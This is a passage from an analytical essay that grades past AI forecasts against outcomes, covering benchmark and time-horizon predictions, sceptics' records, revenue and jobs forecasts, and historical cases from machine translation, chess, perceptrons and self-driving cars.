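The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 settled questions, which included ones on weapons and energy. Both groups overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

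Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This supports relying on AI trends less than it might seem because, as the institute explains, many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, on which both rules do well. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

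### FrontierMath and other benchmarks

Forecasts for the same benchmark can be excellent or terrible. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, and their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

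In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He was more optimistic than most others on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of scientists, economists and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Scores passed his 2026 figure by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Todd (2026) scored this and his other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

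| Forecaster | Benchmark | Target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (expert baseline = 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (computer security) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
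| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Todd | FrontierMath | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | End of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The AI Digest's respondents had good reason to forecast high scores. The record on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% before many of them had answered. They were also unusually bullish about AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But Epoch AI found that these respondents did about as well on the survey as those who expected such machines later.

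Some respondents explained their forecasts, which helps show why they missed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Many who forecast too low on Cybench didn't extrapolate from its past scores and said only that the tasks looked hard. Others thought companies would hide high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were training hard for the test and that scores climb quickly in the middle of the range. Both claims were true, but the forecast was still 7 points too high.

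### Famous open problems in mathematics

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to solve open mathematical problems than to do well on benchmarks. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the median respondent expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A repeat survey of over 1,000 respondents in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054, which was no earlier than the 2023 estimate.

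Researchers in the field had put the halfway point 29 years away in that survey. About 21 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among the problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI, along with the Riemann hypothesis in November.

However, we can infer little about a forecaster's near-term expectations from a median date. Someone with a median of 2054 could, without contradiction, have given 2026 a 5% chance. LEAP's forecasts are easier to judge because they attach probabilities to earlier dates. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027. Todd gave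 7% for 2027. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the result alone does not prove that 10% was unreasonable.

The panel's median also does not show how much its members disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. The proofs favour the first group's view over the second's by 5 to 1. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the worry that expert surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field. This panel was far too pessimistic about mathematics despite that bias.

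Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had got the pace "just right". The recent surprises on the Olympiad medals, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all reflect the same rapid improvement in mathematical reasoning, so a forecaster who underestimated progress on all three made roughly one mistake.

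### Sceptics who reasoned from failures

Gary Marcus is the best sceptic to score, because he publishes dated predictions. In March 2024 he made seven:

- There would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4.
- There would be no massive advance.
- Companies would fight price wars.
- No company would have much of a lasting advantage.
- Nobody would find a robust cure for hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).
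- Lasting adoption by businesses would be modest.
- Profits would be modest too, split among seven to ten firms.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) counted all seven of his predictions for 2024 as correct, with one possible exception because of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. He was clearly right about price wars and the persistence of hallucinations, but the predictions that used the word "modest" are hard to grade. One critic suggested writing out the opposite of each prediction and asking which version describes the year better, which is a good test for anyone grading their own predictions.

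Marcus gave too little weight to the exception for o3. He was right that nobody released a model in 2024 that was as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been of its predecessor, but o3 was one of the new reasoning models that soon contradicted his view that progress had plateaued.

Marcus's record for 2025 is similar. He predicted with high confidence that there would be no AGI that year, and he was right. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of the year. Marcus also predicted that no system would manage more than four of ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Some of those tasks, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, have no agreed standard for passing. In early 2024 he had said that the problems OpenAI's video generator Sora had with physics would not go away, and in January 2025 they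 were still there. But in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast great progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who saw the progress coming.

Marcus therefore did well at predicting that a known weakness would last another year, and badly at predicting that models would not gain a new ability. The first kind of prediction is fairly safe. Predicting no change also did well in the 2022 tournament, and a forecaster who says that AGI won't arrive in the next twelve months gets little credit for being right. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions and later grades them, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. Marcus's score of seven out of seven looks much better, but a forecaster can raise a hit rate by choosing safer predictions.

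Other sceptics named a milestone that AI would have to reach, and AI reached it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems was the time to panic. He complains that people now set a new milestone each time AI reaches the last one, and never revise their views. They could reasonably say that they were wrong about what a solved Millennium problem would mean, since a system can prove a theorem and still be a poor employee, but that error should also make them less confident about what the next milestone would mean.

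### People who extrapolated a trend

In September 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser extended METR's trend in a blog post. He predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. The first forecast came true early if 50% success is enough, since METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February. At 80% success, the best measured horizon in May was still just over 3 hours.

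Whether the second forecast was right depends even more on the standard used to judge it. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, and by December 2025 GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. By that measure, Schrittwieser's forecast came true a year early. But Hong found in November 2026 that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee, so if the forecast is read as being about jobs, it has probably failed so far.

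The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, contained many numerical predictions about the path to superintelligence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

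This grade depends heavily on how the measures are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February grade from 65% to 75%. The group had also published a graph of time horizons that contained a mistake. Horizons were growing at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the model it was supposed to show. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well below the scenario's prediction (74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%), and OpenAI's revenue was slightly above it ($20 billion a year instead of $18 billion).

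The scenario was least accurate about how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for its later, more dramatic stages. One critic pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Its predictions for benchmark scores and data centres were much closer. The project attributes most of the shortfall to having overestimated the speed-up at the start.

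Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made a more cautious extrapolation and revised it within two months. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about 5 hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but her forecast was higher because recent progress might have been faster.

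METR then estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take that number literally and looked at the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once. Agents had also written a working C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. In March, Cotra guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

Although she revised her forecast fourfold after one new model, most of the change was arithmetic. Growth from 12 hours would have had to slow to one doubling in ten months to match her old median, and METR had never measured a trend that slow.

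In August, Cotra scored ten other forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had given five tasks an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by December and five harder ones a 20% chance. Three of the easier tasks were done or probably done: finishing a Pokémon game, solving the hardest Olympiad problem and making a simple visual novel. A four-minute film was on track, and it was unclear whether an agent had organised a child's birthday party. AI had arguably managed one of the harder tasks, producing a result good enough for a top mathematics journal. No agent had organised a wedding, and Cotra expected weak reliability and judgment to cause problems with that task.

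She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still prove accurate, because they implied four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder, but ten tasks are too few to tell.

### Weighing GPT-5 against the trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

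He treated the evidence as 1.9 to 1 against the early date and only 1.2 to 1 against the later one. The difference makes sense. At the start of 2025 he had thought it plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning and get a jump in horizons, to eight hours by the summer. The jump did not happen, which counted against the fastest scenarios. But horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, which counted in favour of steady fast progress.

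A commenter on the Redwood Research blog asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied that his update wasn't mostly from GPT-5 and that the release had only prompted him to write it up.

He was right not to rely on the single release. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. Over that period, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.45 if they doubled every 210 days, and by 1.79 if they doubled every 135 days. These predictions differ by only 23%, while METR's interval for one model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can span a factor of four. Two models would have to come out about two years apart before the two trends differed by a factor of four. A forecaster who wants to distinguish them sooner needs results from many models.

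His forecast still looks too slow. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, and noted that the data were consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by ordinary growth. METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is closer to the 96 days he had thought fairly unlikely. His forecast about automating research can't be scored before 2029.

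### Why the forecasts were too low

Several of these people forecast the same quantity at different times, so we can work out how fast each expected it to grow.

| Forecast | Made in | Growth expected | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Stated directly | 5.6 months |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 5 to 24 hours at 50% success | 5.8 months |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 1.5 to 3.4 hours at 80% success | 7.1 months |
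| Todd | Spring 2026 | 1.5 to 6 hours at 80% success | 4.2 months |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | 12 to over 100 hours at 50% success | At most 3.5 months |

METR's estimate of 3.6 months is faster than all of these except Cotra's revision. Greenblatt and Cotra chose values between the old trend and the recent one. The LEAP experts' median implies a complete return to the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also thought 80% success on eight-hour tasks would take until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of well over two years.

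Todd explains his own errors the same way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the older trend and the faster one. This was defensible, because it would have worked well if progress had slowed, and the record contains only one period of acceleration. Forecasters who always follow the recent trend will look worse the first time progress slows.

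He also says he misread the score scale and underestimated how much a small gain at a low score adds in log-odds. FrontierMath allows a rough check. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 knows the score has just reached 40.7% and extends the past year's growth to September 2026.

| Score at the start of 2025 | Extended in percentage points | Extended in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
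| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Choosing the right scale improves the extrapolation a good deal if the starting score is 2% but hardly at all if it is 24%. The choice of starting score matters more, although the two scores were only weeks apart. The scale probably explains some of Todd's error, but even the worst of these four extrapolations is far above his forecast of 32%, which he made without knowing the 2025 result.

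Few forecasters recorded their reasons, so it is harder to measure how often they gave failures too much weight. The clearest case is in mathematics, where Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Sceptics of language models had long described that gap as a basic limitation, but it closed within about a year. The low forecasts for Cybench also came partly from people who considered how hard the tasks looked and ignored the trend.

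Forecasters probably made most of their errors on time horizons because they expected growth to return to a slower rate, and much of their error on open mathematical problems because they believed AI lacked some necessary ability. We can't tell from the published scores which of these mistakes the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasts of economic effects need to be scored separately from forecasts of benchmark progress. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a tournament had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated other measures, including economic ones to a lesser extent.

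Recent revenue forecasts, by contrast, have mostly been too low. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. About half of that miss came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, which gave revenue as $4.7 billion when it was already about $6.4 billion. From the correct start, the respondents' growth rate would have produced about $22 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 was too low, predicting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may be too high.

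People who forecast what AI would do at work were often too early. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. According to Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, agents fell far short outside programming, and one spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Altman's forecast as one of four misses among five settled forecasts. The other misses were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general. Todd judges company leaders more kindly and says that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

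Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. Like Marcus's prediction about AGI, this is a weak success because assuming no change would have given the same answer. Forecasters slightly underestimated how much people would use AI. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Longer-range forecasts about work depend so much on the question's wording that it is unclear how to score them against future results. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so most of that 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

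Some large claims will be settled much sooner. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* recounts. The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* takes the opposite view, citing chatbots that did not grasp that an event in 2025 can't have caused one in 2024. It also cites the conservative forecasts of experts and superforecasters, but their recent record on benchmarks weakens that part of the argument. That record may be a poor guide to such long-range questions, though. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about risks by 2100.

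## Earlier forecasts that turned on single failures

Since the early days of AI, forecasters have taken particular failures as proof of a lasting limit. Four cases are old enough to check. In the first three, critics correctly described what the methods of their time could not do, but expected the limits to last longer or apply more widely than they did. In the fourth, rare failures were a good reason to expect a long delay.

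| Case | What failed | What people inferred | How long the inference held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Programs could not tell which meaning of "pen" a sentence required (1960) | Fully automatic, high-quality translation is impossible | About 50 years | Programs that learn from large amounts of text |
| Chess | Programs lost to novices (by 1965) | Digital computers are near their limit | 2 years | A better program, then much faster computers |
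| Perceptrons | Single-layer networks can't compute some simple functions (1969) | Networks with more layers are probably a dead end | 17 years | A practical way to train several layers |
| Self-driving cars | Rare situations led to crashes | Driverless cars will not be common by 2020 | Still true in most places in 2026 | Limited service areas and remote help, so far only in some cities |

The cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often such forecasts go wrong.

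### Machine translation and the box in the pen

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own estimate, probably the only person in the world who spent more than half of his working time on machine translation. By the end of the decade the field had hundreds of researchers, many of whom thought a working system was close, and he had become its leading critic. His 1960 paper, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, bases its four-step argument on a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

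1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator has to choose one.
2. The neighbouring words don't settle the choice. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that enough surrounding text would fix the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers.
3. Readers choose the enclosure because they know how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.
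4. A machine would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense, because they can infer them. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine.

Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) says that translation as good as an average qualified translator's was unattainable for a fully automatic system, "not only in the near future but altogether". In an appendix, he concluded that no existing or imaginable program could reliably translate one example sentence.

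Bar-Hillel invented the sentence to make programs fail, so it is not evidence of how often they would fail. He admitted he had no idea how common such sentences were, and that a whole article might not contain one. The sentence was much better evidence that the programs lacked an ability, because his explanation of the failure also predicted failures on countless other sentences.

Bar-Hillel was more hopeful about partly automatic translation, in which a person corrects the machine's output, but this forecast failed sooner than his pessimistic one. He thought commercial centres for such translation had a serious chance of becoming a reality with the computers expected within a few years. The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work when an official committee, ALPAC, reviewed the results. ALPAC (1966) found that correcting a machine's output took as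 long as translating from scratch. The Air Force's machine-aided translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

ALPAC also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which read better than the output of systems ten years newer. The demonstrators had used simple or selected text, while the later systems had to translate a general scientific article. Hand-picked successes had misled the optimists, and sceptics can make the same mistake with failures.

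The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996), a historian of the field. But ALPAC was more careful about the distant future than its reputation suggests. It considered a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who agreed that machine translation was then useless without human correction. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible, but thought nobody could predict when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

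Programs that learned from existing translations eventually ended the stagnation. Researchers at IBM revived statistical translation in the late 1980s, and Google launched its translation service in 2006 and moved it to neural networks in 2016. Bar-Hillel had warned his colleagues against overestimating statistics, but he had also written, correctly, that machines unable to learn would never consistently translate well. He wrongly assumed that people would have to build in the facts and the rules for reasoning about them.

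Machine translation became useful long before it could handle Bar-Hillel's sentence about a box in a pen. When DeepL was new, the magazine Tablet found that it chose the right meaning of "pen" in French, German, Spanish and Polish but not in Portuguese or Italian. In a later test by Farrell, DeepL and Google Translate chose an Italian word for an enclosure, while GPT-4 chose the writing tool. Farrell doesn't think this proves Bar-Hillel wrong, because the sentence is ambiguous even for people. The boy might live on a farm and have left his box in a sheep pen.

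Bar-Hillel's sentence is now so well known that translating it correctly proves little. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test, with 1,200 new items that require common sense. Neural translation systems from around 2020 preferred the right translation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hundreds of millions of people were already using such systems by then. A forecaster who had waited for machines to pass Bar-Hillel's test would have missed the spread of machine translation, because most users could tolerate the errors. Hutchins (2014) notes that even the disappointing systems of the 1960s satisfied many people who needed a translation quickly.

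### Chess and the first-step argument

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that a chess program Simon wrote with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. The only improvement Dreyfus could see in nine years was that computers now played badly on a full-sized board instead of a smaller one.

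His explanation was that a good player first notices that some part of the board looks promising, and only then works through moves and replies. Programs could only work through the moves, and the number of sequences to examine grows exponentially. He thought programs played checkers well because working through the moves is enough in that game. He inferred that intelligent activities differ in kind and that, for digital computers, "the boundary is near".

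For chess, that inference failed within two years, when Dreyfus lost a 1967 game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician, had arranged the game and described the result with relish in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A newsletter printed the moves beside Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. The remark may well have been true in 1965, but he had used it to support a claim about what computers would be able to do.

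Mac Hack's win against Dreyfus was weak evidence of the program's strength. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as a beginner. Papert's report that the program played creditable tournament chess is better evidence.

Papert identified several errors in Dreyfus's reasoning that forecasters still make. Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as a sign that no algorithm would work. He relied on early programs that had played very few games and were almost certainly full of bugs. He also mistook limits of a particular test set-up for limits of the technology. For example, he thought a robot that needed minutes to pick up a block was unlikely ever to play ping-pong. But the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and they cut the time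 by a factor of ten while his paper was in press.

Dreyfus also ignored the size of computers. Papert accepts estimates of about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead therefore requires examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences in chess but only 7⁶, or about 118,000, in checkers. If computing power doubles every two years, computers make up this roughly 6,200-fold difference in about 25 years. Real programs skip many sequences, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a difference in quantity can look like a difference in kind. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 30 years later than Simon had forecast.

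Dreyfus made a stronger argument in 1965, but only in passing. If any movement towards a goal counts as progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. He later developed this into a general criticism of AI forecasts, called the first-step fallacy. Mitchell traces the term to Bar-Hillel in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). An early success makes later steps more likely only if those steps are of the same kind.

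Some people hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, but its methods were of little use outside games, and the language models of 2026 come from a different line of research. A forecaster in 1997 would have had no sound basis for extrapolating from chess ratings to general ability.

Dreyfus's better argument was that winning at chess is not a step towards general intelligence. If that is right, losing at chess is not much evidence that general intelligence is out of reach, which weakens his own use of the chess failures.

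The argument is also weaker against an aggregate trend than against a single achievement. Chess programs succeeded at chess without succeeding at other tasks, but a language model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. This is some evidence that the steps are of the same kind.

Dreyfus was partly right about how good chess players think. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned to judge which moves were worth examining, beat one of the best conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions. But AlphaZero ran on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought could not have anything like a player's sense of where to look.

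### Proofs about perceptrons

A mathematical proof that a system cannot do a task is the strongest evidence of a limit, but it applies only to the systems it describes. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. In 1958, as Mitchell recounts, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could not do some very simple tasks.

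A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- Both inputs are 0: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first is 1: w₁ > θ
- Only the second is 1: w₂ > θ
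- Both are 1: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can work, however long the training or however fast the computer. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can tell whether an image contains an odd number of black dots only if at least one of its feature detectors covers the whole image.

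A second layer solves the problem for two inputs. One unit in the first layer outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 if both are. The final unit outputs 1 if the first unit does and the second does not. Researchers already knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train a network with several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending their subject to many layers would be sterile, and said that others should test it. They proved nothing about whether anyone would find a good training method.

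That judgment had much more influence than its evidence justified. Interest in neural networks fell sharply, although historians disagree about how far the book was responsible. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in an essay for the 1988 *Daedalus* special issue *Artificial Intelligence*, describe how AI research had divided into two schools. One used logic and studied problem solving, while the other used statistics and studied learning. Many in the first school were ready to believe that the second had failed.

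In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which adjusts weights by passing errors back through the layers, could train networks that solved such problems. Others had found versions of the method earlier. Larger datasets and faster chips did not make these networks clearly the best at recognising images until 2012. The leading language models of 2026 are neural networks with many layers.

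The proofs are still correct, and they settle the question for single-layer perceptrons. But they would hold whether or not deeper networks worked, so they provide almost no evidence either way about the future of neural networks as a whole. A year earlier, Papert had criticised Dreyfus for generalising from one failed method and ignoring the effect of larger computers. Both criticisms also apply to Papert's own judgment about multilayer networks.

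### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, the sceptics who pointed to rare failures made better forecasts than the optimists, at least up to 2020. Mitchell lists several predictions for that year, none of which came true. In 2015 the Guardian predicted in a headline that its readers would become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. In 2016 Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year.

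Driving requires a much lower rate of serious errors than most office work. In the late 2010s, American roads had about one death for every 90 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. The few thousand faultless miles of a demonstration are far too few to show this.

A single death could be strong evidence, though. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. Investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and lost track of her path each time. Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles. The chance of at least one death in that distance was about 3% if the cars were as safe as the average driver, and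 about 28% if they were ten times as dangerous.

The death therefore favours the second hypothesis by more than 8 to 1. This figure is rough because the national average includes motorways and the test car had a human driver whose job was to step in. But it is far higher than the ratio of 1.006 for a failure found by trying 100 prompts, because nobody had searched for this failure, the distance driven was roughly known, and avoiding pedestrians is a central part of the job.

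Rare situations come in too many varieties for engineers to list in advance. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Bar-Hillel had described this kind of difficulty in 1960. He used the term "80% fallacy" for the belief that, once 80% of a problem is solved, the remaining 20% will take only a quarter of the effort already spent. He expected it to take many times the effort of the first 80%.

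But the failures justified expecting driverless cars to be late, not ruling them out. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By early September 2026, its service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), though Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counts 13 metropolitan areas. On 14 October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

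Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 51,000 a day, which was a record for the state, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which is mainly a problem of cost. The service is large enough to prove wrong anyone who thought driverless taxis were impossible, but most Americans still live outside the areas it covers.

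Waymo's cars can't drive everywhere. The company got this far by choosing its service areas, mapping them in detail and employing remote staff to advise cars that get stuck. Bar-Hillel recommended a similar partnership for translation, in which people handle what the machine can't. Unusual conditions still cause trouble. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. A forecast about self-driving cars therefore has to specify whether it covers taxis in selected cities or private cars on any road.

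Forecasters could infer little about other kinds of AI from the delay. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who warned in 1984 that funding for all of AI could collapse if autonomous vehicles failed to appear. The cars did miss their 2020 deadline, but investment in AI grew enormously over the next few years because of language models. In 2021 Mitchell expected the field to keep alternating between booms and "winters", but no winter has followed so far. A chatbot can be useful with an error rate that would be disastrous in a car, so rare errors held back cars much more than chatbots.

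### From a failed method to a stalled field

As with the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a real limit on one method holds back a field only until researchers find another. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a failure reveals such a limit, and that each year there is a chance r that researchers find a way around it. The probability that the limit still holds after n years is then

0.95 × (1 − r)ⁿ

| Chance of a new method each year | Limit still holds after 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
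|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 57% | 20% |
| 30% | 47% | 3% | Practically 0% |

If a limit has a 5% chance of being overcome each year, it will probably last a decade but probably not three decades. Bar-Hillel's forecast about translation fits this pattern fairly well. If the chance is 30% a year, even a correctly diagnosed limit will probably be gone within two years.

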